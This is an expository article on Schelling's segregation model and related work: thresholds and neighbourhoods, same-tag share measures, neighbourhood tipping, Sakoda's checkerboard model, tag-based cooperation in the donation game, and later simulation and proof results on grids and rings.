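# Schelling Segregation and Spatial Sorting by Tag

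## Tags, neighbourhoods and the cost of helping

Schelling's segregation model describes how a population of two recognisable groups can separate in space without anybody planning it. The American economist Thomas Schelling gave a first version in *Models of Segregation* (1969), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and developed it at length in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Agents occupy squares on a board. Each one wants at least a certain share of its neighbours to belong to its own group, and it moves if the share is lower. The model is famous because the agents end up more segregated than they ask to be. When every agent wanted only half of its neighbours to be from its own group, about four in five were by the end.

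Schelling was concerned with segregation by colour in the United States, but he left out organised exclusion, legal or illegal. He also left out the economic sorting of rich from poor, which separates colours too where colour is correlated with income. He allowed that his own subject, the unorganised choices of individuals, might rank only third in importance, since organised exclusion involves civil rights and economic sorting involves social equity. The analysis is abstract enough to fit other divisions, such as boys and girls or officers and enlisted men.

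In a separate body of work, mostly by biologists, physicists and social scientists, agents also carry a visible mark, but they choose whether to help each other instead of where to live. Helping means giving up something to benefit another agent, and the choice can depend on the other agent's mark. Together, the two literatures raise the questions of how weak preferences about neighbours produce strong separation and whether that separation lets cooperation survive.

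### What an agent sees and when it moves

A tag is a visible marker that other agents can respond to. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* gives school ties, club memberships, tribal costumes and religious creeds as examples. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tagged AI agents with either the name of a model family or a neutral colour. In Schelling's model, each agent has one of two tags, which it cannot change or hide. The tag is unrelated to other traits, such as wealth, kindness or honesty, unless the modeller adds a rule linking them.

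An agent's neighbourhood is the set of positions it takes into account or interacts with. On a square grid, modellers usually use either the von Neumann neighbourhood, the four squares that share a side with the agent's own, or the Moore neighbourhood, which adds the four squares at the corners (Szabó and Fáth, *Evolutionary games on graphs*). Schelling mostly used the eight squares of the Moore neighbourhood, and sometimes the 24 squares around the agent in a five-by-five block. An agent at the edge of the board has only five of the eight squares, and an agent in a corner has three. Some recent models use much larger neighbourhoods. Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, count everyone within a distance of ten squares, an area of more than 300 sites.

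Neighbourhood size can greatly change the share of an agent's neighbours that have the same tag. If red and blue counters alternate like the colours of a chessboard, an agent that looks at the four squares bordering its own has no neighbour of its own colour, while an agent that looks at all eight surrounding squares finds that half of them match. Schelling has a similar example in which men and women sit alternately around a dinner table. Counting themselves, guests are outnumbered two to one if they look only at the next chair on either side, but belong to a majority of three to two if they look one chair further. Each agent's neighbourhood centres on its own position, so neighbourhoods overlap and the map has no district lines.

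The threshold is the smallest share of same-tag neighbours with which an agent is content to stay. Boke and colleagues write the share as

q = n_s / (n_s + n_o),

where n_s is the number of neighbours with the agent's own tag and n_o the number with the other tag. Empty squares do not count, nor does the agent itself. An agent whose q is below the threshold moves, and an agent with no neighbours at all is content. Suppose a red agent has three red neighbours, three blue ones and two empty squares around it. Its q is 3/6, or 50%, and with a threshold of 50% it stays. If one of the red neighbours leaves, q drops to 2/5, or 40%, and the agent now wants to move although it has done nothing and no blue agent has arrived.

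A threshold is a minimum and does not specify what an agent would like best. In the standard version, an agent with a threshold of 50% is equally satisfied whether half or all of its neighbours are like it. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) calls the threshold "homophily", a word sociologists use for the general tendency to form or keep ties with similar others.

On a grid, a discontented agent can move only to a vacancy, or empty site. Schelling found that leaving 25% to 30% of the squares empty gave his agents a reasonable choice of where to move without making the board too empty. In models where agents reproduce, offspring need an empty site too. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* gives four settings for the classical model: the size of the grid, the threshold, the density of occupation and the percentage of agents in the minority. The rule for choosing a new site is an additional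 setting.

### Reading the same-tag share

The same-tag share, s, measures how far a population has separated. It is the average of the share q over all agents, and it is hard to interpret without knowing its expected value under random placement.

When two groups of equal size are placed at random, about 50% of an agent's neighbours are of its own kind. Schelling checked this by scattering 138 agents, marked as stars and zeros, over a board of 208 squares. On average, 53% of a zero's neighbours were zeros and 46% of a star's neighbours were stars. The figures differ because the two kinds happened to have different numbers of blank squares around them. A share of 50% does not rule out patches or patterns. On the same random board, 13 agents had no neighbour of the opposite kind, about as many as chance would produce, and a perfectly regular chessboard arrangement also has a share of 50% when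 neighbours are counted on all eight surrounding squares.

When groups differ in size, each has a different baseline, the share of same-tag neighbours expected under random placement. If 90% of a large population is blue and 10% is red, randomly placed blue agents have on average about 90% blue neighbours, and red agents about 10% red neighbours. Averaged over everyone, the same-tag share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, even though there is no sorting.

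Suppose next that the red agents gather until half of their neighbours are red. Being a neighbour is mutual, so whenever a red agent has a blue neighbour, that blue agent has a red one. Schelling used this to derive a rule for a board without empty squares, under which the majority's percentage of opposite-colour neighbours equals the minority's multiplied by the ratio of minority to majority agents. Here, 50% × 1/9 gives the blue agents 5.6% red neighbours. Their share of blue neighbours has risen only from 90% to 94.4%, while the red agents' share of red neighbours has risen fivefold, from 10% to 50%.

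| | Share under random placement | Share after red agents gather | Sorting on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue agents (90%) | 90% | 94.4% | 0.44 |
| Red agents (10%) | 10% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Everyone | 82% | 90% | 0.44 |

The last column is the observed share minus the baseline, divided by 100% minus the baseline. Both groups get the same figure, as they should, because each is separated from the other. For groups of equal size, this reduces to 2s − 1, where s is the observed share. Boke and colleagues use this measure, which is 0 for an integrated population and 1 for a completely segregated one.

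Researchers who study real cities have the same difficulty. Their closest equivalent to the same-tag share is the isolation index, which Brown University's *Explanation of segregation measures* defines as the share of an average group member's neighbours who belong to the same group. The US Census Bureau's *Housing Patterns* notes that measures of this kind depend on the relative sizes of the groups, and lists an adjusted version, eta-squared, that corrects for this. The more common dissimilarity index avoids the problem by measuring the percentage of a group that would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same mix as the whole city.

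### The donation game

In Schelling's model, agents respond only to their neighbours' tags and cannot help one another. Studying cooperation requires a model in which an agent can help another at a loss to itself, and the simplest is the donation game. Each of two agents decides whether to help the other. Helping lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by b, where b is larger than c. Refusing changes neither payoff. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's own first and its partner's second.

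| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Agent does not help | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

An agent gains 1 by refusing to help, whatever its partner does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the partner helps, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner does not. But if both refuse, each gets 0, when they could have had 2 each by helping. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Its severity depends on the ratio c/b, which is one third here. *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* (2026) uses this ratio because it always lies between 0 and 1. Some models let only one agent act at a time. In *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012), for instance, a donor decides whether to help a passive recipient, though each agent takes both roles over many rounds.

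Evolutionary models do not need this reasoning. As Szabó and Fáth explain, an animal does not choose its strategy deliberately, and its payoff represents reproductive success, so strategies with higher payoffs leave more descendants. In models of societies, learning and imitation replace reproduction. If agents meet at random, the outcome is the same and helping dies out. When 60% of a population helps, a helper earns on average 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 per meeting, and an agent that never helps earns 1.8. The difference is always c, regardless of the number of helpers or the size of the benefit. Helping can survive if helpers meet other helpers more often than non-helpers do, by a margin that depends on b and c.

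### Four strategies towards two tags

Tags look like a promising way to bring that about, because an agent that can see its partner's tag can use it to decide whether to help. An agent can help partners with its own tag, partners with a different tag, both or neither, which gives four strategies.

| Strategy | Towards own tag | Towards other tags |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | helps | refuses |
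| Universal cooperator | helps | helps |
| Egoist | refuses | refuses |
| Help others only | refuses | helps |

The names of the strategies vary between papers. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (2025) calls universal cooperation "altruism" and helping only outsiders "cosmopolitanism". Elsewhere, universal cooperators are called "humanitarians" and helping only outsiders is called "traitorous". Including the strategy of helping only outsiders, odd as it may seem, avoids assuming that whoever helps outsiders also helps their own group.

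An agent responds to its partner's tag and cannot see the partner's strategy. Two ethnocentric agents with the same tag earn 2 each, and two with different tags earn nothing. An ethnocentric agent that meets a universal cooperator of the other tag gains 3 while the cooperator loses 1, just as an egoist would. Within its own group, the ethnocentric agent is as easy to exploit as a universal cooperator, since an egoist with the same tag gets its help and returns none.

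### Who lives beside whom, and who helps whom

A red ethnocentric agent plays the donation game once with each of its eight red neighbours. It earns 16 if they are all ethnocentric and loses 8 if they are all egoists. A red egoist with eight ethnocentric red neighbours would earn 24. The same-tag share is 100% in all three cases.

The same holds for a whole board. Suppose red and blue separate completely, and each side is a random mix of half ethnocentric agents and half egoists. Away from the border, an ethnocentric agent receives help in half its meetings and earns 0.5 on average, while an egoist earns 1.5. Helping declines just as it would if red and blue had never separated. The outcome depends on strategy assortment, r, which is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the chance that a defector's partner does. Both chances are one half here, so r is 0 even though the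 sorting by tag is complete.

The value of r can also be close to 1 without any sorting by tag. This happens if red and blue are mixed at random over the board, so that the same-tag share is 50%, while universal cooperators occupy the left half and egoists the right. Cooperators then have cooperators around them almost everywhere and earn 2 per meeting, while egoists earn nothing except along the line where the halves touch.

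Who lives beside whom and who helps whom are separate questions. Schelling's agents have tags and thresholds but no strategies, and the donation game has strategies but no locations, so answering one question does not answer the other. A cluster of one tag will also be a cluster of helpers only if some process links tag and strategy, as happens when offspring inherit both from a parent and settle next to it.

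## How mild preferences produce separate neighbourhoods

### Seventy agents in a line

Schelling's simplest experiment arranged two kinds of agent in a line rather than on a board. He set their order from a column of random digits, using odd and even digits for the two kinds, and wrote them as 35 stars and 35 zeros. An agent's neighbourhood was the four agents on each side of it, and its threshold was one half, so a star stayed only if at least four of its eight neighbours were stars. Agents near an end had fewer neighbours and wanted at least half of those to be their own kind.

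Twelve stars and 14 zeros were discontented at the start. They took turns from left to right, and each moved to the nearest point where half its neighbours would match it, pushing in between two others. An agent that had become content by its turn stayed put. No agent tried to predict what the others would do. The first to move, the star second from the left end, passed six agents to reach a suitable place, and the next two stars to move settled right beside it. Eight agents that had become discontented in the meantime moved after the original 26 had had their turns, and then everybody was content.

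By then the line consisted of six unbroken runs, with 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 members, or about 12 on average. The same-tag share had reached 81.5%. This figure can be checked from the runs, because only agents within four places of a boundary have neighbours of the other kind. Ten pairs of neighbours straddle each of the five boundaries, which makes 100 mismatches out of 540 when each pair is counted once from each side. Thirty of the 70 agents had no neighbours of the other kind.

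With a threshold of one half, everyone would be satisfied if stars and zeros strictly alternated or formed runs of five. But Schelling got runs of 12, and other random sequences gave similar results, most often six runs averaging 12 members. When he cut the neighbourhood to three agents on each side, the runs shortened to seven or eight, again about twice the minimum.

Schelling then rolled a die to remove 17 of the zeros, so that stars outnumbered them almost two to one. Every remaining zero was discontented, and after one round all 18 formed a single run. Zeros move to places where several zeros already stand close together. As zeros become scarcer, such places disappear faster than the zeros do, so the zeros all move to the few that remain.

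When Schelling limited how far agents could travel, many members of a small minority could not reach a place where half their neighbours matched, so he let them settle for the nearest place with three matches out of eight. These places are more common. Agents stop at them and others join, and unexpectedly the runs grow until everyone has the half they originally wanted, after travelling less far than they would have without the limit.

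### From the line to the board

Agents on a line can shuffle along to make room for a newcomer, but on a flat surface it is unclear who should move and in which direction. In *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, a history of the model, Hegselmann (2017) writes that Schelling ran into this difficulty while experimenting with his son's coin collection, and that the mathematician Herbert Scarf suggested a checkerboard with enough blank squares to allow movement.

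Schelling's board had 13 rows and 16 columns, and held the 138 randomly placed stars and zeros described earlier. Each agent again wanted at least half its neighbours to match it, now counting those on the eight surrounding squares. A discontented agent moved to the nearest vacant square that met its demand, with distance measured in horizontal and vertical steps. At the start, 25 stars and 18 zeros were discontented.

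Schelling played the same starting position twice. When he worked outwards from the centre, five-sixths of the zeros' neighbours ended up being zeros and four-fifths of the stars' neighbours ended up being stars. The number of agents with no neighbour of the other kind rose from 13 to 54. When he worked down from the upper left corner, the separation was stronger, and two-thirds of the agents had no neighbour of the other kind. The order of moves changed the map and the degree of separation, but both final boards were highly segregated.

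Schelling went on to vary what the agents wanted and how many there were of each kind.

| Setting | Same-tag share expected at random | Same-tag share after moving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, both want half | 50% | zeros 83%, stars 80% |
| Equal groups, both want about a third | 50% | below 60% |
| Nearly equal groups, zeros want about a third, stars want more | about 50% | zeros 67%, stars 71% |
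| Twice as many stars as zeros, both want about a third | zeros 33%, stars 67% | zeros 67%, stars 80% |

Schelling moved the pieces by hand, without sticking to an exact rule for the order of moves, and considered his samples too small to generalise from seriously. The percentages therefore describe single boards, and the contrasts between the rows are more informative. A demand for one-third like neighbours produced only slight separation, while a demand for half produced a great deal, with the steepest rise between about 35% and 50%.

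In the third row, the stars were much more demanding than the zeros but ended up only a little more separated. Because being a neighbour is mutual, groups of equal size must have the same average share of like neighbours on a full board. These groups could differ only because they left different amounts of space around themselves. Stars had 5.35 neighbours on average and zeros had 4.55. When Schelling divided the blank squares between the two territories, 17% of the stars' area was vacant, compared with 37% of the zeros'.

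The last row shows that unequal numbers strengthen the sorting, even after allowing for the larger group's higher baseline. On the 0-to-1 scale introduced earlier, the zeros score 0.5 and the stars 0.4, while equal groups with about the same demand score less than 0.2. The zeros, who are the minority, also clustered more tightly, with 6 neighbours each against just under 5 for each star.

Schelling explained the effect with an imaginary board occupied by a single colour. Newcomers of another colour arrive one at a time, each wanting at least some company of its own kind. The first has nobody to join, the second can only join the first, and the third joins those two. However modest their demands, all the newcomers end up together, because otherwise they would have no neighbours of their own colour.

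### Why the sorting overshoots

Agents respond to their own neighbours, so some are discontented on a randomly mixed board even though the average neighbourhood would suit everyone. If a large board is full and holds equal numbers of the two tags at random, each of an agent's eight neighbours matches it with probability one half. The eight neighbours can then match or differ in 256 equally likely ways. One of these gives no matches, 8 give one match, 28 give two and 56 give three. An agent that wants at least four matches is therefore discontented in 93 of the 256 cases.

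| Matches wanted out of 8 | Chance of being discontented |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9/256, or 4% |
| 3 | 37/256, or 14% |
| 4 | 93/256, or 36% |
| 5 | 163/256, or 64% |

The average agent has four matches, which is enough for the first three rows, but more than a third of the agents that want four fall short. The share was similar on Schelling's line, where 26 of 70 agents (37%) were discontented. On his board, where many squares were empty, 43 of 138 (31%) were discontented.

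These agents are only the first to move. Another 70 of the 256 outcomes give exactly four matches, so 27% of agents are content but will want to leave as soon as one matching neighbour does.

Each move affects two sets of neighbours. Suppose a red agent with two red and six blue neighbours moves to a distant vacancy with five red and three blue neighbours. At the old site, two red agents lose a neighbour of their own kind and six blue agents lose one of the other kind. At the new site, five red agents gain a neighbour of their own kind and three blue agents gain one of the other kind. Eleven agents are better off and five are worse off. Any of those five that were only just satisfied before will now want to move, which is how one departure leads to another.

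With a threshold of one half, a discontented agent has more neighbours of the other kind than of its own, and it moves only to a site where it has at least as many of its own. Each move therefore increases the number of matching pairs of neighbours relative to mismatched pairs, starting from about equal numbers on a random board. Because the board has a limited number of pairs, the moves must eventually stop. At that point, either everyone is content or the discontented agents have no suitable vacancy left.

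Some mixed patterns would leave everyone content, but they are fragile. In a full chessboard pattern, interior agents have exactly as many matching neighbours as they need, so if one leaves, the four nearest agents of its colour drop to three matches out of seven and become discontent. Agents along the edge are discontent even if nobody leaves, because only two of their five neighbours match. Runs and patches of one colour are sturdier, since an agent in the middle of one can lose several matching neighbours and remain content.

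Schelling gave three reasons why the outcome depends so steeply on how many matching neighbours agents want. When they want more, more of them are discontented at the start. Each one that moves also seeks a place with more of its own kind, and so becomes a matching neighbour to more agents. Finally, each move upsets more of the agents that were content before, and the three effects compound one another.

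Schelling also found that a larger neighbourhood weakened the tendency to separate, at least for moderate demands and groups of nearly equal size. The coin-toss calculation is consistent with this for a mild demand. An agent that wants nine matches among 24 neighbours has an 8% chance of being discontented, compared with 14% for an agent that wants the same proportion, three among eight. For a demand of exactly half, however, the chance rises from 36% to 42%, because an even split becomes less likely as the number of neighbours grows.

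### A neighbourhood with a boundary

In Schelling's line and board models, every agent has its own neighbourhood. His second model has a single area with a fixed boundary, such as a block, a school or a club, and only the ratio of the two colours inside it matters. Everyone prefers the area to elsewhere, but each person has a limit on the ratio of the other colour to their own. People inside leave if the ratio exceeds their limit, and people outside enter if it is within theirs. The most tolerant enter first and the least tolerant leave first.

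In his first example, 100 white and 50 Black people might live in the area. Both groups have the same even spread of limits. The most tolerant person accepts two people of the other colour for each of their own, the median person accepts one, and the least tolerant accepts none. Some mixtures would satisfy everyone present, such as one made up of the 25 most tolerant people of each colour.

This mixture does not last, because it attracts outsiders. A 26th white person, who accepts up to about 1.5 Black residents per white resident, finds less than one and moves in. That raises the ratio of white to Black residents to 1.04, and the least tolerant Black resident, whose limit is 1.00, leaves. The ratio is then 1.08, and the next person's limit is 1.04. Each departure raises the ratio by more than it raises the limit of the least tolerant Black resident remaining. Even if no more white people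 came, the ratio would be 1.30 against a limit of 1.20 with 20 Black residents left, and 2.60 against 1.60 with ten left. But more white people do come, because the area suits more of them as Black residents leave, and it ends up with all 100 white people and no Black residents.

If Black residents predominate at the start, the same process runs the other way and the area becomes entirely Black. These are the only two stable outcomes. Which one occurs depends on the starting numbers and, in some cases, on how quickly each group moves.

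Greater tolerance makes stable mixtures possible. Suppose there are 100 people of each colour and the most tolerant accept five of the other colour for each of their own. The 80th most tolerant person in each group then accepts a ratio of one to one, and a mixture of 80 and 80 is stable. But an area of one colour is also stable, because nobody from the other group wants to enter first. To reach the mixture, more than a quarter of that group would have to enter together.

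Greater tolerance does not always produce a mixed neighbourhood. If the white group in this example is twice as large as the Black group, the mixture disappears because too many white people are willing to come. Schelling found that limiting the number of white residents to 40 restores the mixture, with about 40 Black residents. Making the 60 least tolerant white people unwilling to accept any Black neighbours has the same effect, because they then stay away.

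### Tipping

Schelling used the bounded area to analyse what people at the time called neighbourhood tipping. A neighbourhood tips when so many members of a recognisable minority have moved in that the earlier residents begin to leave. The political scientist Morton Grodzins had described the process in 1957, and cited 20% Black residents as a common estimate of the most that white residents in some eastern cities would accept.

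Schelling's analysis gave no reason to expect a break at that point, as the summary of his 1969 memorandum also notes. A neighbourhood can tip below the level that most of its residents would tolerate, because the least tolerant leave first. Imagine 100 white households, of which 80 would stay until the neighbourhood was 20% Black. Ten others would leave at 10%, and the last ten as soon as the first Black household arrived. Suppose that Black households buy every house that comes up for sale. If one of the 80 tolerant households happens to move away, the neighbourhood becomes 1% Black and the ten least tolerant households leave. It is then 11% Black, so the next ten leave. That brings it to 21%, and the remaining white households leave too.

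"Tipping point" can mean one household's limit or the point beyond which the whole neighbourhood keeps changing. Hegselmann finds both meanings in Grodzins and credits Schelling with separating them in a 1972 paper.

The incoming group can have a tipping point as well. If some Black households are willing to be a small minority, they move in whenever houses become available, and the process starts by itself. If none are, an all-white neighbourhood is stable until something disturbs it, such as a coordinated move by several households. Expectations can also speed up the change, because residents who believe their neighbourhood is bound to tip may leave early if they fear losing money by waiting, and their departure strengthens the belief of those who remain.

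Schelling's book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978) treats tipping as one case of critical mass. For example, whether people keep coming to a seminar or a volleyball game depends on how many others do.

### Reading motives off the map

Schelling wrote in the abstract of his 1971 article that "inferences about individual motives can usually not be drawn from aggregate patterns." The main reason, as his experiments show, is that quite different motives lead to the same pattern.

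On one board, agents wanted three neighbours of their own kind among the eight surrounding squares and did not care who occupied the other five or whether they were blank. Just over 75% of neighbours ended up matching, and 38% of agents had no neighbour of the other kind. That is close to the outcome when agents refuse to be in a minority. An observer who saw only the final boards could not tell which agents had wanted to avoid being in a minority and which had only wanted some neighbours of their own kind.

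The same difficulty arises in Schelling's bounded-area model. He first assumed that people tolerate the other colour only up to a limit, then asked what would change if they preferred mixed neighbourhoods. The calculations are identical if people who prefer a mixture still leave at the same ratio, when their own group becomes too small a part of the neighbourhood.

Where someone chooses to live may reveal little about their preferences, because people can choose only from the neighbourhoods that exist. Schelling observed that American metropolitan areas had many districts that were almost all white or almost all Black. Few had neither group above about three-quarters of the population, and those seldom stayed mixed for long. A household that would like an even mixture therefore has to choose a district dominated by one group, and may end up on the same street as a household that wanted no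 mixture at all.

In Schelling's model, mild preferences can segregate a city, but strong ones would too. Neither the model nor a city's segregation is therefore enough to establish whether its residents want to live apart. That requires studying the residents themselves.

Agents' preferences can sometimes show in the final pattern, though. When Schelling gave agents an upper as well as a lower limit on matching neighbours, they needed many more moves to settle, and more of them could fail to find a satisfactory place. The minority tended to form lines instead of compact patches, because lines put more majority agents next to minority ones. Blank squares formed clusters as agents left areas where only one colour lived.

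### Sakoda's checkerboard

The social psychologist James Sakoda moved pieces around a board two decades before Schelling did. Sakoda, an American citizen, was among the people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast whom the United States confined in camps during the Second World War. While held there, he studied camp life as a researcher, and he wrote his doctoral thesis on one of the camps, Minidoka. According to Hegselmann, an appendix to the 1949 thesis contains the first checkerboard model of social interaction. Red and black checkers on a six-by-six board moved one square at a time, towards their own colour in one round and away from the other colour in the next. These alternating moves drew each colour into a cluster, with a gap between the two. Sakoda compared the result to the formation of factions and ghettos.

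James Sakoda published a computerised version of his model, *The Checkerboard Model of Social Interaction*, in the first issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology* in 1971. Schelling's article appeared in the second. Both models place two groups on a board with empty squares. Members of each group judge a position by who is near it and move if they can find a better one. Clusters form without anyone directing the moves.

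The models differ in what agents take into account and when they are satisfied. Sakoda gave each group an attitude towards its own members and another towards the other group, usually +1, 0 or −1. An agent adds up its attitudes towards everyone on the board, giving less weight to those further away, so that someone four squares off counts half as much as someone one square off. The agent then takes the best position within reach, normally a single step away. Schelling's agents consider only their immediate surroundings, and stop looking once the share of neighbours like themselves reaches a threshold. Schelling's result is surprising because this threshold is modest and the share agents end up with is much larger. Sakoda's agents have no such threshold and always want more of what they like.

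Sakoda's model covers many more situations than Schelling's. By changing the attitudes, he could represent groups that attract each other, or a group that pursues another that dislikes it. One of his results bears on Schelling's warning against inferring motives from the overall pattern. Agents that disliked the other group ended up in about the same arrangement whether they liked their own group or were indifferent to it.

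Hegselmann argues that Schelling's model is, in a certain sense, an instance of Sakoda's. If agents have an attitude of +1 towards their own group and −1 towards the other, count only the eight adjacent squares, and are satisfied when the sum is zero or more, they stay wherever they have at least as many neighbours of their own kind as of the other. This is Schelling's threshold of one half. With attitudes of +1 and 0 and a minimum sum of three, the result is Schelling's version in which agents want at least three neighbours of their own kind and are indifferent to the other group. Hegselmann has to replace both Sakoda's board-wide view and his rule that agents always take the best position. He acknowledges that the claim holds only if the table of attitudes is the essential part of Sakoda's model. Someone who considers the other two features essential would say only that the models are related.

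Sakoda's article was cited far less than Schelling's. Hegselmann searched Google Scholar and found two citations of it in its first ten years. By 2016 it had 198, while Schelling's article had 3,440 and *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* had 6,440. Hegselmann finds no misconduct. Schelling could not have found Sakoda's unpublished appendix by searching the literature, and Sakoda could hardly have come across Schelling's memorandum.

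He attributes much of the difference to equipment. A reader could play Schelling's model with coins on a coffee table and watch the clusters form in a few minutes, and Schelling urged people to do so. Sakoda's model required sums over the whole board, and a single run would have taken hours by hand. It needed a computer, which few social scientists could use, and Sakoda's own machine, an IBM 1130, had no screen to show the moves. By the time personal computers with screens became common in the 1980s, newcomers knew Schelling's model from his writings and programmed that one. Sakoda had meanwhile devoted himself to statistics and a programming language for social scientists, and had done little to promote his model.

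Hegselmann also points to the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the tendency of eminent scientists to receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. In 1971 Schelling was already a celebrated strategist of nuclear deterrence, and segregation was a leading political issue. The explanation is plausible, but it fits less well with the reception of Schelling's own tipping model. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same formal structure in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) to explain how people join a riot, and he acknowledged Schelling as its source. By 2015 his article had been cited more than twelve times as often as Schelling's 1972 paper on tipping. Hegselmann suggests that Granovetter's account was clearer and that the checkerboard may have drawn attention away from Schelling's other models, but he leaves the question open.

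## Which movement rules and thresholds produce sorting

Schelling moved his pieces by hand and could try only a few settings. Boke and colleagues simulated 54 versions of his model on a 101 by 101 grid with two groups of equal size, and ran each version over a wide range of thresholds and densities. Depending on the version, an agent inspects the nearest vacancies first, inspects vacancies anywhere at random, or favours nearer ones but can also inspect distant ones. It accepts any vacancy, only one that raises its same-tag share, or only one that meets its threshold. The versions also differ in how many sites an agent can inspect before giving up, and in whether a site can hold more than one agent.

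### How few first movers it takes

In the versions that behave as Schelling described, the population stays mixed at low thresholds and separates abruptly once the threshold passes a critical value, usually between 35% and 50%. This value depends on how many agents are discontented at the start and how far the effects of their moves spread.

When agents are placed at random, the standard deviation of an agent's same-tag share is about 50% divided by the square root of the number of neighbours. That is 18 percentage points for eight neighbours but only 4 points for 157, the average number within ten squares when half the sites are occupied. A threshold of 35% therefore leaves only about 0.01% of agents discontented in the large neighbourhood, compared with the 14% calculated earlier for three matches out of eight. A single arrival or departure also changes the share more in a small neighbourhood.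 These two effects explain why Boke and colleagues found that the critical threshold rises with the neighbourhood's radius.

Very few initial movers are enough to start sorting. When agents searched at random on a half-full grid, separation began at a threshold of about 35%, at which hardly any agents away from the edges were discontented at first.

When agents took the nearest suitable vacancy instead, separation on the same grid began only at a threshold of about 45%. A short move leaves an agent with many of its old neighbours, so its share of like neighbours changes little, and the move disturbs only agents close by. Nearest-first search also produces long, finger-like patches with a lot of border between the groups, while random search produces compact blocks. As the modellers widened the typical search distance, the critical threshold moved smoothly from about 45% to the value for random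 search.

Schelling's agents moved to the nearest acceptable site, yet with his eight-square neighbourhood the critical threshold for sorting was about 30%. Boke and colleagues attribute this to the small neighbourhood, which means that more agents move at the start, each move has a larger effect, and most moves take an agent out of its old neighbourhood.

Vacancies give agents somewhere to move, and they also leave each agent with fewer neighbours, which makes the share of like neighbours more variable. To separate these effects, the modellers let several agents share a site, so that nobody needed an empty one to move. They concluded that extra room to move matters only in some cases, mostly ones with unrealistic settings, and that vacancies affect sorting mainly by changing the number of neighbours. As the grid fills up, agents have more neighbours and the critical threshold under random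 search rises from 35% to 40%. Under nearest-first search it falls to the same 40%, because nearby vacancies run out and agents have to travel further. At high thresholds, the remaining vacancies form a buffer between the two groups.

### Swaps on a ring

None of these 54 versions lets two agents swap places, but most of the mathematical results are about swaps on a ring with no vacancies. A ring has no ends, so every agent has the same number of neighbours. A cluster on a ring is a run of consecutive agents with the same tag.

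*An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues, 2012) gave the first rigorous analysis of the model without random errors. Each of n agents on a ring gets one of two tags by a coin toss. Its neighbourhood consists of itself and the w nearest agents on either side, and its threshold is one half. At each step two randomly chosen agents swap if they have different tags, both are discontented, and the swap would make both content. If the ring is long enough relative to w, the swapping stops after finitely many steps with a probability that approaches 1 as the ring grows. The average run of same-tag agents is then at most of order w², regardless of the size of the population. The chance that a randomly chosen agent belongs to a run longer than λw² is at most c^λ, where c is a constant below 1.

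The proof uses what the paper calls a firewall, a run of at least w + 1 agents with the same tag. Each agent in it has at least w matching neighbours out of 2w, so none ever wants to leave. A red run cannot extend past a blue firewall, so to limit the length of runs it is enough to show that firewalls of both colours form within about w² positions of any agent.

In a random starting arrangement, the chance that a stretch of 6w agents contains a clear surplus of one tag, say red, does not depend on w. Blue agents inside it are discontented and leave when their turn comes. The stretch turns entirely red, forming a firewall, unless too many red agents just outside it leave first. The outcome depends on the order of these departures, which is nearly random, so a theorem about ballots from 1887 gives the odds. If a candidate with a votes beats one with b, and the votes are counted in random order,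 the winner leads throughout the count with probability (a − b)/(a + b). Here the lead is of order √w and the total is of order w, so the blue agents leave soon enough at either end with a chance of about 1/√w, and at both ends with a chance of about 1/w. A walk along the ring therefore passes about w stretches of length 6w before reaching a red firewall, and about as many before reaching a blue one.

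Brandt and colleagues call the final state "nearly integrated". That is true of the ring as a whole, where colours alternate many times, but an agent in the middle of a run longer than its neighbourhood sees only its own tag. Schelling's line also had short runs and a high share of same-tag neighbours.

### Why more tolerant agents can end up further apart

Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013), in *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation*, kept the ring and the swaps but considered other values of the threshold τ. A discontented pair now swaps as long as neither loses matching neighbours. The results change at τ = 1/2 and at τ = κ, where κ is about 0.353. These results hold for large w and for rings much longer than w.

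| Threshold | Final state |
|---|---|
| Below 0.353 | A randomly chosen agent almost certainly never sees a swap in its neighbourhood, and runs stay short |
| Between 0.353 and 0.5 | A randomly chosen agent almost certainly ends up in a run of length e^(w/d) or more, where d is a constant |
| Exactly 0.5 | Runs are at most of order w² |
| Above 0.5 | Complete segregation, with all agents of each tag in a single run |

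Agents in the second row demand less than those in the third, but their runs are far longer, growing exponentially with w rather than as w². Raising the threshold within the second range also shortens the runs. The paper leaves open the case where τ equals κ.

The outcome depends on how common discontented agents are at the start relative to stable stretches, both of which are rare. A stretch of w + 1 agents is stable if at least τ(2w + 1) of them share a tag, because those agents will then stay content whatever happens around them. Suppose a discontented red agent leaves and a blue one takes its place. Nearby red agents lose a matching neighbour, some of them leave too, and a blue run forms and spreads. A red agent beside this run has only blue neighbours on one side, so it can stay content only if red agents make up a proportion of about 2τ on its other side, which is more than 70% when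 τ is above 0.353. The blue run therefore spreads until it meets a stable red stretch or a red run that has grown in the same way.

With w = 60, the value Barmpalias and colleagues used in simulations of 100,000 agents, a threshold of 0.30 leaves about three agents in a million discontented at the start, while a stable stretch begins at roughly one position in eight. If a run starts, it stops almost at once. At 0.38, about one agent in 450 is discontented, but a stable stretch begins at only about one position in 11,000, so runs spread a long way before anything stops them. At 0.45, about 12% of agents are discontented, so runs start close together and soon collide with runs of the other colour. For large w, κ is the threshold at which discontented agents and stable stretches become equally rare.

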